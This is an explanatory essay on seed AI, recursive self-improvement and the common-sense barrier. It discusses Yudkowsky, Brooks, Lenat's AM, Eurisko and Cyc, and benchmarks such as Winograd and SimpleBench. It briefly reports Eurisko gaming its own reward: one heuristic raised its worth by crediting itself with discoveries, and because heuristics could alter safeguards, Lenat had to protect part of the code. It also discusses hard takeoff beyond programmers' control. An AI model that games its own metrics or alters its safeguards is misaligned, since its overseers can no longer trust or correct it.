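# Can a few decades of AI research match thousands of years of human thought? The hubris debate over seed AI

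## What is seed AI, and why has it been called hubris?

A seed AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that would begin with modest general intelligence, understand its own design, and improve that design repeatedly until it matched or passed its makers. The proposal dates from the late 1990s, and critics have called such plans hubris. They point out that humans took thousands of years to learn what they now know, while AI research is only a few decades old and has struggled to give programs everyday common sense. Defenders answer that a machine can start with accumulated human knowledge instead of rediscovering it, and that ambitious goals drove the field's progress.

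The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

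Seed AI is a proposal for a machine that starts below human intelligence and improves itself past it, whereas Good's machine is already above the human level when the explosion starts. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It was in use by September 1998, when *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced a half-finished design document to a mailing list and gave "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles. A year later, in a list message headed *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky claimed to have coined the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached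 the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure by nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) added that the machine would be "initially dumber than human".

The definition shifted slightly over the next three years. When version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out in May 2000, Yudkowsky's notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, still described a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) refers to a companion text from the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and describes an AI "designed for" self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes the system better at finding further improvements. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*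 (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper that became the standard account, kept nearly the same wording and was eventually published in a 2007 collection.

The change from "can" to "designed for" matters because it lets a program qualify as a seed AI while it is still too weak to improve anything. Under the 1999 definition, a seed AI must already be able to rewrite itself. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong is stricter and requires that the AI rewrite itself "without human intervention". In Yudkowsky's own scheme, that happens only near the end of the process, and people do most of the work for most of the time before then.

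### From a weak mind to a self-improving one

The third part of *Levels of Organization* explains how a seed AI would grow. Yudkowsky starts by contrasting evolution with human engineers, who routinely plan coordinated changes. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it hardly ever produces two changes that are useful together and harmful apart. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" of DNA stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also wreck almost everything the organism already does unless millions of other changes happened throughout the genome at once.

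From this he concludes that designers could build intelligence in a different order than evolution did. Human ancestors evolved an immense stock of specialized machinery first and general intelligence last, as a thin recent layer on top. Designers can plan for the whole from the beginning, so they could start with a primitive general intelligence and develop it into a complex one. As soon as the whole system works at all, whatever intelligence it has can help build the rest.

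So the builders first need a complete mind, even if its quality is very poor. Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on the search for one key principle, such as logic or parallel processing, that would yield all the rest. Most of his paper describes the layers he thought a mind could not do without: code at the bottom, then senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Even a primitive version of such a system would not be simple, and he called getting it to run stably a heroic feat in itself. The AI cannot help much with this because it has no general intelligence until its parts work together, a difficulty he described as a chicken-and-egg limit.

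Once the weak mind is running, it can start trying to improve itself in small ways. A stupid AI has trouble understanding complicated systems, including its own design, so the programmers give it small components to improve, each with a simple, clear measure of performance. Even this could be useful, because people find such work dull and do little of it, while a computer does not get bored and can run through long sequences of simple steps very fast.

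Yudkowsky also thought an AI might overtake people early at programming. He compared a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who paints a picture one pixel at a time, because people have no sense organ for code. If the AI's builders worked out how senses function in a mind, they could give it one for code. It might then program better than they do while remaining well below them at most other things.

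Feedback begins when the AI improves one of its own components, because that component then depends partly on the AI's own ability. Any later improvement to the AI, whether made by its programmers or by the AI itself, may let it improve the component further. A second round of gains does not guarantee a third. If the AI has reworked only a few small parts, the extra gains will also be small, far less than what the human programmers add.

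To track how far this has gone, Yudkowsky divides development into stages, which he calls epochs, on several scales. Three of the scales have four epochs each. He compares the bottom end to an optimizing compiler, an ordinary program that translates human-written code into machine instructions and makes them run faster.

| Epoch | What the AI understands of its code | How its self-improvement goes | Its share of the work |
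|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can change code without changing the method the code carries out, as a compiler does | It applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to fix | It adds nothing noticeable beyond an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | It grasps simple purposes, for instance that two different ways of storing a list do the same job | More computing power buys a little more improvement, at exponentially rising cost | It improves a handful of components, and programmers do nearly everything |
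| 3 | It can connect a measure of usefulness to a particular algorithm, and so invent and test new ones | It always has some improvements in view, but only its programmers open up new kinds | It may do a large part of the work, though progress depends on the programmers' creativity |
| 4 | It can trace a line from the idea of intelligence down to its own source code, and add a new process of thought | Some of its changes make it clever enough to see possibilities it could not see before | It makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time |

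The scales are separate because an AI can advance on one without advancing on the others. An AI at the third level of understanding can invent algorithms, but they may all be worse than the ones it already has. Another scale measures overall intelligence. It runs from "tool-level" programs, which do what their programmers specify or learn in a single domain, through "prehuman" systems to "infrahuman" ones. An infrahuman AI has the same basic kind of intelligence as a person but substantially less of it. As a test, Yudkowsky suggests asking whether people who talk to it recognize a mind on the other end.

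He deliberately ended all the lists early because he considered what comes next a taboo subject among AI researchers. He then named the missing stages: the AI contributes as much as its programmers, then more, and at some point progress can continue without them.

Yudkowsky argues that a seed AI needs considerable intelligence to begin with. Recursive self-improvement, he writes, is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI." A trivial program left to tinker with itself would stay in the top row of the table for good. In a message to another mailing list discussion, *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it friendly to people. The figures aren't based on any calculation, but they show that he thought the main difficulty was general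 intelligence, the same unsolved problem that everyone else in AI faced.

Yudkowsky conceded that an unintelligent process might in theory set off the chain by itself, since evolution has no intelligence and still produced general intelligence, given enough time. He thought this a poor basis for a plan, and a disturbing prospect, because he could see no way to give such a process anything like human morality.

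Yudkowsky anticipates the charge of hubris in the paper itself. In its third part, he assumes that someone has had some success in building a general intelligence and asks what might happen afterward. "This may seem like hubris," he concedes, but he argues that the exercise teaches things that bear on how to design the earlier stages. AI researchers of the time had seen too many promises of human-level machines fail and did not like to discuss the prospect. Yudkowsky therefore asks readers to consider what advantages a mind might have over a human one, and to judge separately how audacious it is to claim that a given AI project could achieve them, or could do so in under fifty years.

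### The accumulated-knowledge argument

Put as a chain of steps, the case against seed AI runs like this:

1. Human competence rests on knowledge that people built up over thousands of years.
2. AI research has had only a few decades, and its programs lack common sense.
3. Reproducing that knowledge in a machine would take effort on a comparable scale.
4. So seed AI is not feasible soon, and expecting it is hubris.

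This argument is reconstructed from different writers with different purposes. One of them, Yudkowsky, grants much of its opening. He describes human culture as a runaway growth of knowledge in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn, while people's brains stay much the same. He calls this weak self-improvement; in strong self-improvement, the learner also becomes more intelligent. His list of the advantages people had over the AIs of 2002 begins with flexible general intelligence, an enormous base of evolved complexity and years of experience of the real world. He also says that attempts at computer-based intelligence had so far failed.

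The fullest source for the claim about scale is *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He wrote it 62 years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which he treats as the start of the field. Brooks wrote as an insider. By his own account, the approach to robotics he started in 1985 had led to more than 20 million robots in people's homes.

Brooks compares human-level AI to chemistry. People have tried for thousands of years to understand chemistry and turn it into engineering, and chemists still make new discoveries. They also had a financial motive, since turning lead into gold would have made them rich, but nobody can do that in a useful way even now. Brooks argues that human-level intelligence may be just as hard or harder, so he expects it to take "a hundred years, or more, of concerted effort". He later considers two hundred or five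 hundred years, and ends by suspecting that it will take hundreds.

Brooks gives other examples of slow progress. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, although Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide commercial use. People had been saying for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. The question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) had been open in its current form for 47 years when he wrote, though working on it requires no equipment. Brooks warns that being full of hubris about what technology and Silicon Valley can do may not be nearly enough. He is addressing the technology industry's confidence in general and does not mention seed AI by name.

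Every item on Brooks's list took a long time, so the list shows that such problems exist, but not that AI is one of them. Brooks suspects that it is, though he allows that his prescriptions for research might soon turn out to be wrong, probably because of something that most researchers had not yet heard of. The chemistry example is weak because a science can be incomplete for thousands of years and still support a good deal of engineering. Chemists still make discoveries, but chemistry has long given people dyes, fertilizers and drugs. Gravitational waves are a better example, because the method and the main technologies were available and the work still took another 48 years.

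Brooks's argument also doesn't establish what the accumulated-knowledge argument needs. Chemistry was slow because people had to find out how matter behaves. AI researchers similarly have to find out how minds work, and that might take centuries however much a finished machine would then need to know. The claim that reproducing human knowledge takes an effort comparable to the original one (premise 3) concerns the content of what people have learned, from metallurgy to contract law. One can easily believe either claim without the other. Perhaps minds are extremely hard to understand, but a machine that could learn as people do would pick up existing knowledge by reading. It may also be that the principles of learning are fairly simple and machines are held back by the sheer amount they have to learn.

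The two difficulties would also affect different stages of Yudkowsky's plan. If minds are hard to understand, the plan is in trouble from the start, because he puts general intelligence first and guesses that it makes up four fifths of the work. The content of human learning matters much less at that stage. A weak mind that adjusts one small component of itself, and checks the change against a test its programmers wrote, does not need to know any chemistry. It would need such knowledge later to match people in every field. Common sense is harder to postpone, because it is doubtful that a mind without any would count as even weakly general. Of everything in premises 1 to 3, the lack of common sense most directly threatens the first step of the plan.

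### Possible, soon, or runaway

If all three premises are true, it follows that seed AI will not arrive soon. But people who call the project hubris often seem to mean more than that. They may mean that humans could never build seed AI, or that runaway improvement is a fantasy. These are separate claims, and the argument is much more relevant to some than to others.

The comparison with thousands of years of human thought has almost no bearing on whether seed AI is possible at all, because that effort is finite. An argument that seed AI is impossible would have to look more like another of Brooks's ideas, that humans may not be intelligent enough to understand or build a mind at their own level. He remarks that everyone would be astonished to see a robot dolphin designed by dolphins. He raises this limit on human intelligence as a possibility, but says he tends to believe that building such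 a mind is just really hard.

Yudkowsky's argument that seed AI is possible is conditional. About 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a physical system that learns and reasons, though he grants that some barrier might prevent human designers from doing the same. If there is no such barrier, and people build an AI of roughly human ability, he argues that it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that this AI could never learn to improve its own source code, given that its human programmers had managed to. The inference is strong, but it gives no reason to think that human-level AI will be built. A sceptic of Brooks's kind would disagree with Yudkowsky about that, or at least about the date.

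The critics had good reason to attack the target date. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed completing a seed AI by 2010 and said that 2005 would be better. These were deadlines rather than the dates he thought most likely. He set them because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first and be used for war, and he warned that nobody could count on finishing by 2005. Still, he thought the goal realistic enough to plan an institute around, and 2010 passed without a seed AI. By 2002 his tone had changed, and he described his position as a hybrid. He held that general intelligence might be extremely hard to achieve, but that it would still be a mistake to expect AI to reach the human level and then stop.

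One of Yudkowsky's comparisons, between brain growth and computing power, does bear on timing. Over some five million years, from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, the prefrontal part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to what one would expect in a primate. Computing power per dollar, which was then doubling every eighteen months, grew by as much in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky admits that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so the comparison doesn't predict when AI would arrive. But it does show that the time a slow process needed is poor evidence of the time a different process will need, which is a reason not to treat the length of human history as a forecast.

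We can infer very little from thousands of years of accumulated knowledge about whether a seed AI's improvement would keep accelerating once it began. A seed AI that took three centuries to build might surpass its makers within a month of starting work on itself, while one built next year might make a few improvements and get stuck. Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but Yudkowsky noted in a later study that many people have since questioned this. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed the kinds of self-improving software and analyzed the limits that computation itself might place on the process. Brooks dismisses the scenario, calling those who spread it "hype-notists" and complaining that they have no idea how anyone would build what they predict.

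Yudkowsky's own view also changed. *Creating Friendly AI* treated an extremely fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. It distinguished a slow takeoff, in which the AI needs months or years to pass the human level, from a hard one, in which it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. A year later he no longer predicted a speed, though he was still confident that AI would not linger at the human level. He argued that it would be too great a coincidence if every avenue of improvement closed at exactly the level of *Homo sapiens*. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder. If each rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next, small causes can have very large effects. If not, progress stops after a few rungs. He thought the steady acceleration of human culture could not show which would happen, because human brains hardly changed during it. He admitted that he had "no idea"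 where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay, or how fast things would go beyond it.

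## Why did common sense look like the barrier?

The complaint that AI programs lack common sense was fair for most of the field's history, and many AI researchers made it themselves. From the late 1950s until the 1990s, researchers usually gave programs knowledge by writing it down as explicit facts and rules. This worked quite well for narrow subjects such as blood infections, but badly for the things every adult knows. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, learned this more thoroughly than most. He had started out by building programs that made discoveries, and then tried to get one to improve itself.

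### What a two-sentence story leaves out

Most everyday knowledge never appears in print. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: nobody eats while asleep; other people can normally see a person's nose but not the heart; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump, but half a table isn't a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such facts out, because their writers assume that everybody knows them, and stating them aloud might insult the listener. A programmer who wants to put them in a machine has no text to copy them from and must think of each one.

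To get an idea of how many there are, take a story of two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, worked through this example, which they had from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Any reader understands that Wellington outlived Napoleon and that he heard the news, though the story mentions neither. To reach the same conclusions, a program would need to know at least this much:

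- People react to an event only if they know about it and care about some part of it.
- To know about an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear of it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once, and each person lives for one unbroken stretch of time.
- News of a famous person's death travels widely, and it is especially likely to reach people with close ties to the dead person, including enemies.
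- Wellington and Napoleon were important contemporaries and bitter enemies.
- European countries had been in regular contact for centuries.

Each item raises further questions, such as why anyone would bother to carry the news to Wellington. To answer that one, Lenat and colleagues had to add that listeners are curious and that speakers like to feel important, and they ended up drawing a tree of human goals with self-preservation near the top. They also point out that if Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day, no reader would expect Wellington to hear of it. The program would also need to know something about respect between old rivals to explain why the death of a bitter enemy made Wellington sad rather than pleased.

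Exceptions are another difficulty. The rule that people can see each other's noses but not each other's hearts fails during surgery and in a dark room. Lenat and colleagues describe a medical rule that looks safe: if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The rule fails if the patient misunderstood the question, misremembers or lies. A programmer can add an "unless" clause for each case, but there is always another case, and the subjects people lie about change with social attitudes.

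The rule came from the field of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow subject. Such a program has no knowledge of what asking a question is. It would apply the rule just as well if someone renamed the rule's terms F083 and F002. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from Lenat's project, makes the same point about software for skin diseases. The software lacks the knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases, so nothing would stop it from examining a rusty car.

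### Logic, and an objection to it

McCarthy had set out a plan for dealing with this in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He imagined an "advice taker", a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by deduction. By his definition, a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. His example was a man at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. Given sentences about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about when a person can walk or drive, the program should deduce that the man must walk to his car and drive to the airport.

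People could improve an advice taker just by telling it things. McCarthy thought this had to come before learning, since a program that cannot take in a fact when someone states it will hardly be able to learn that fact from experience.

Deduction turned out to be easier than capturing common sense. In 1978 the computer scientist Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge in logic. McDermott recalls in *A critique of pure reason* (1987) that the proposal inspired a small community of researchers. He had shared their hopes, but by 1987 he no longer believed that deduction makes up much of ordinary thought. McCarthy wrote in 1983 that people understood common-sense facts and methods only very partially, and he called this the key problem of AI.

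Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT when he began writing about AI, thought the whole plan mistaken. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs lacked something other than facts and rules. People sometimes reason step by step with explicit statements, mostly when a task is difficult or unfamiliar. The rest of the time they recognize a face, drive to work or find the right remark without consulting any rule. Dreyfus later called this the difference between knowing-that and knowing-how. He held that knowing-how depends on a background of bodily skill, goals and culture, which lets a person see what matters in a situation. More rules would not supply this background, because someone has to judge when each rule applies, and a further rule for that judgment would raise the same problem.

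Dreyfus also objected to how AI researchers measured progress. When they got a program to do something impressive in a small domain, they concluded that they had taken the first step toward general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy. A man who climbs a tree is closer to the moon than he was on the ground, but he isn't on his way there. The early promises of human-level machines had rested largely on such steps.

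The complaint about first steps is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular step leads nowhere. That depends on whether the remaining obstacles resemble those already overcome. For programs built on hand-written rules they didn't, and Dreyfus was right about that decades before most of the field agreed with him. But his main argument applies only to putting human skill into a machine as explicit symbols, so it is narrower than his conclusion. A neural network can learn to recognize a face by adjusting millions or billions of numerical connections as it processes examples, without anyone stating the rules. It may still lack other things Dreyfus thought essential, such as a body, but his case against rules doesn't show that it must fail.

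### AM, a program that made discoveries

Lenat began with discovery rather than everyday facts. His program AM, which he finished at Stanford in 1976, explored elementary mathematics with no particular problem to solve. It started with some concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. Each concept had a record with named slots for information such as its definition, known examples and estimated worth. AM kept a list of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and ranked them by the reasons for doing them. It took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics, and added the new concepts and tasks that resulted.

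Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that AM formed new concepts by editing the definitions of old ones. AM defined "a set of sets" by a short program in the computer language Lisp, which checks that something is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that program defines a related, more general idea. AM would then look for examples of the new idea and for patterns among them. In this way it got from sets to arithmetic. One of its heuristics favored extreme cases, so after defining the divisors of a number it looked at numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM went on to rediscover Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

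After that, AM's discoveries became poorer. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) describes the obvious explanation, which was that AM could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Rules of thumb about sets are not much help with prime numbers. But Lenat also came to think that the early success had been partly a fluke. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many mathematical ideas take only a line or two to define in it, and a small change to one of these definitions often yields another sensible idea. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to code that long seldom produce anything interesting.

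Other researchers doubted that anyone could tell why AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of a common fault in AI research, which is to build large, impressive programs without clearly stating their theoretical content. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure. In response to such criticism, Lenat conceded that AM had about 150 rules by one count, rather than 243, and that some of them were very big, but he maintained that he had described the control structure correctly. He said the obscure parts dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs and were a real source of AM's power.

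Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, granted that AM's behavior was novel and interesting but called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder to Lenat, noting that AI projects usually get brief attention and then nothing more, whereas Lenat had at least tried to explain what went wrong. Haase agreed that the promise of AM "was not borne out", since no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

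The dispute matters for seed AI because an unexplained success is a poor guide to what a bigger program would do. If AM's results came from general rules of discovery, researchers could hope to extend those rules to other fields, but there was much less to extend if the results came from the fit between Lisp and mathematics.

### Eurisko, and heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat tried to remedy AM's limitations by letting a program work on its own heuristics. In Eurisko, which he conceived in 1976, every heuristic was itself a concept with its own record, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, both written as large blocks of code, sometimes more than a page long, and almost any change ruined them. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of small slots for things such as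 quick checks, thorough checks and conjectures. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce usable heuristics, for the same reason that changes had worked in AM.

For example, a heuristic that Lenat labels H12 had a good record, and another heuristic was to generalize anything with a good record. Eurisko therefore made a copy of H12 in which an AND in the conditions became an OR. The copy counted as relevant much more often than H12 did, but it wasn't useful in any more cases. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It tried these out part of the time, tracked how they did, and made permanent the one that was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

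Some of the new heuristics were harmful. One rose almost to the top of the scale of worth, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. It turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Since the heuristics could alter any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, he set aside a small protected part that they couldn't change. Another heuristic would have removed every heuristic that the machine had made, but Eurisko happened to remove that heuristic itself early on, which solved the problem. Lenat had also wanted the program to improve the code that controlled it, but its changes there always caused bugs.

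Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated a battle, compared the two fleets, and proposed general rules that would favor the winning design. It tested these against earlier battles and used the rules that held up to guide the next designs. Most players brought about 20 large ships to the 1981 national tournament. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Many of the old designs had become useless, but some of the general heuristics still helped, such as one that favored choices just short of the extreme.

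Eurisko improved itself in a modest way, since a rule it found one year made its search better the next. But Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and said that neither he nor the program could have won alone. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he reviewed the results, threw out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked.

Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the rules and learned little about naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and staffed them with 101. After one hit, each ship still had 100 people and could fight on as before. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet would look like. This was an advantage in a game where every law was in the rulebook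 and a simulation could settle any question within half an hour.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. Eurisko found a compact element for three-dimensional computer chips that computes two logical functions at once. In elementary mathematics, it had produced about a thousand new concepts after about 500 hours of computing. Of these, 200 were interesting and 11 of those were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic for set theory or number theory. Eurisko occasionally improved its own code, but most of its attempts were useless or were bugs.

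### Why Lenat turned to common sense

In 1983 Lenat attributed this record mainly to how a program represents its knowledge. He argued that a good set of slots was even more necessary than new heuristics, and that Eurisko did best in fields that people had hardly explored and a computer could simulate. Two years later Lenat and colleagues concluded from decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding that none of these could grow much without a large base of real-world knowledge. They argued that people learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. A program that knows only a few hundred things will rarely find a close match, so it learns slowly however clever its methods are.

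Eurisko's results give some support to the 1985 diagnosis that a lack of common sense was the barrier. In one set of runs, it simulated animals that competed and reproduced with mutations. The animals hardly improved when the mutations were random, but they improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, for example by linking a weaker defense in combat with a keener sense of nearby predators. So a little knowledge about which changes go together helped a lot. But nobody gave Eurisko a large stock of everyday knowledge to see whether it would then keep improving. The diagnosis was an inference from a series of disappointments, and badly chosen slots or the lack of any way to test ideas outside a simulation might explain many of them.

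Eurisko is still the most relevant evidence on seed AI from that period. The weak mind Yudkowsky describes would also begin with small changes to its own parts, judged by simple tests. Eurisko shows that a program with very little general intelligence can do this and sometimes benefit. It also gives a reason to expect that good changes will run out unless the program has, or can get, more knowledge.

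### Cyc and the million hand-written rules

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began to build that knowledge by hand in 1984 in a project called Cyc, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its plan rested on the assumption that somebody had to encode the world's knowledge down to some level of detail and that there was "no way to finesse this". Lenat and colleagues argued that an online encyclopedia would be of little use because the AI of the day could extract practically nothing from ordinary text.

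The staff would begin with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, each of a different type. They translated each article's statements into Cyc's own language and attached each fact to the most general concept for which it was true. They then added what the writer had assumed readers knew and what readers had to infer between sentences, as in the story about Wellington. Finally, they asked Cyc questions that anyone who had read the article should be able to answer. A wrong answer meant that a fact or a method of reasoning was missing.

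The first article the team tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. To follow it, a reader has to know that fuels get used up, that processes start and stop, and that factories turn one substance into another because the product is worth more. The team was surprised by how much of the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

About 30,000 articles would remain after that. A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would copy the entry for something similar and edit it, using the entry for pewter to make one for Britannia metal, for instance. At one paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years, and Lenat and colleagues hoped to nearly finish within a decade. In 1985 each article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

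They expected this knowledge to make programs less brittle. For the doctor's question, the person entering the rule would tell Cyc that an interview is a kind of questioning. Cyc already had general facts about communication and memory, including that a listener has to understand a question and that a speaker has to want to answer truthfully. From these it could infer that the rule fails when the patient misunderstands, lies or misremembers, so nobody would have to list the exceptions to each rule.

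By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work. The staff had written about a million statements by hand, built from about 100,000 basic concepts, and Lenat reports that Cyc had inferred millions more. Exceptions had forced large changes to the design. The original language of records and slots was awkward for statements about what people believe, or statements involving "every" or "between", so the team moved to a richer form of logic. They dropped most numerical estimates of certainty because nobody knew the real numbers. Cyc now treated a statement as true by default, and only in certain contexts, and compared arguments for and against when statements clashed. The rule about seeing people's noses, for example, didn't apply in a context of total darkness. One prototype application checked personnel records for absurdities, such as a hiring date earlier than the employee's date of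 birth.

Lenat meant the million hand-entered statements only to give Cyc enough knowledge to start learning from text. He thought a program could not learn from text until it understood language, and could not understand language until it knew a good deal about the world, so people had to supply that knowledge by hand first. From the mid-1990s, Cyc was to learn more and more by reading. Lenat admits that he and Shepherd knew in 1984 that they had little chance of success, but they saw no alternative. In 1995 he believed the shift to learning by reading was near, and his hopes for the next ten years were "very high".

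The transition did not happen as Lenat had planned. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, found customers and kept adding knowledge, much of it still by hand. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements, but it had not learned to educate itself by reading or become the common foundation for other AI programs envisioned in the 1985 plan. The economist Robin Hanson has defended the project's focus on knowledge, but few researchers followed its method.

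Lenat thought that programs could not learn from reading until people had entered common sense by hand. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, did learn from reading without that hand-built base. Training adjusts a model's connections so that it predicts the next word better, and everyday facts often help with that prediction even when no sentence states them outright. Tests are needed to show how much common sense the models have gained this way. Lenat was right that the programs of 1985 could get almost nothing from an encyclopedia, but he was wrong to treat this as a limit on machines in general.

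Lenat's experience with Cyc supports the view that a self-improving program needs a great deal of knowledge to work on, and it would be a serious objection to any seed AI that started with almost none. It gives much weaker support to the claim that acquiring such knowledge must take an effort comparable to humanity's own, because the person-century of work that had gone into Cyc by 1995 measures the effort of writing common sense down one statement at a time.

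## Do AI systems have common sense now?

"Common sense" covers at least four abilities: knowing everyday facts, drawing everyday inferences, coping with the physical world, and doing all of this reliably. People rarely separate them because almost every adult has all four, but machines have acquired them at very different rates. By late 2026, the best language models reasoned about everyday situations described in text roughly as well as ordinary people did. They were far worse at working out what was happening in a picture or video, and robots still couldn't do most housework.

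Few people now dispute that language models know everyday facts. Current chatbots have no trouble with Lenat's examples, such as the fact that nobody eats while asleep. Even SimpleBench's makers, who built the test in 2024 to expose the models' weaknesses, granted that language models beat non-specialists on the vast majority of written tests. People still disagree about what the models can do with the facts they know.

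### The Winograd Schema Challenge

For most of the 2010s, the best-known test of everyday inference was a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the first example. Levesque's own first example became the standard one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
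- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

Readers take "it" to mean the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, usually without noticing that the word is ambiguous. The two sentences have the same grammar and differ by only one word. To choose correctly, readers seem to need to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

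The pairing also defeats simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The designers planned to use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that guessing would score 50%. People score about 95%. The designers also tried to leave out pairs that word association could settle. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

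The challenge looked very hard at first. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58% of 60 pronoun problems right. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had scored 90.1%. Both were language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on similar pronoun problems, without being given rules about containers.

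In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that machines had passed the test without acquiring dependable common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped design the challenge, and Kocijan had built the system that scored 72.5%. The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, machines would have to as well, and they now called this assumption a mistake.

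The sentences also had flaws. Word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273, including one in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, since the word "repaired" is associated with roofs more than with trees. The collection left out large parts of everyday life, and only one pair dealt with what people know about each other's beliefs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that clever engineers would find ways to solve this narrow problem without getting any closer to understanding language.

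Passing the test was weak evidence of common sense, but that doesn't mean the models had none. Kocijan and colleagues rely partly on experiments in which scores fell sharply once researchers corrected for flawed sentences and for answers that had leaked into the training data. They acknowledge that those experiments covered only models trained specifically for the task, not the more general models that came later. They suggest that a better test might have a program answer open questions about a long document, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use chatbots for both every day, but hardly anyone grades the results.

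### Trick questions and unfamiliar games

SimpleBench is harder to pass by recall, because many of its questions look like familiar puzzles but depend on something any adult would notice. One question gives the numbers of ice cubes dropped into a hot frying pan, and the solver must say how many whole cubes are left after three minutes. The answer is zero whatever the numbers are, because the ice has melted.

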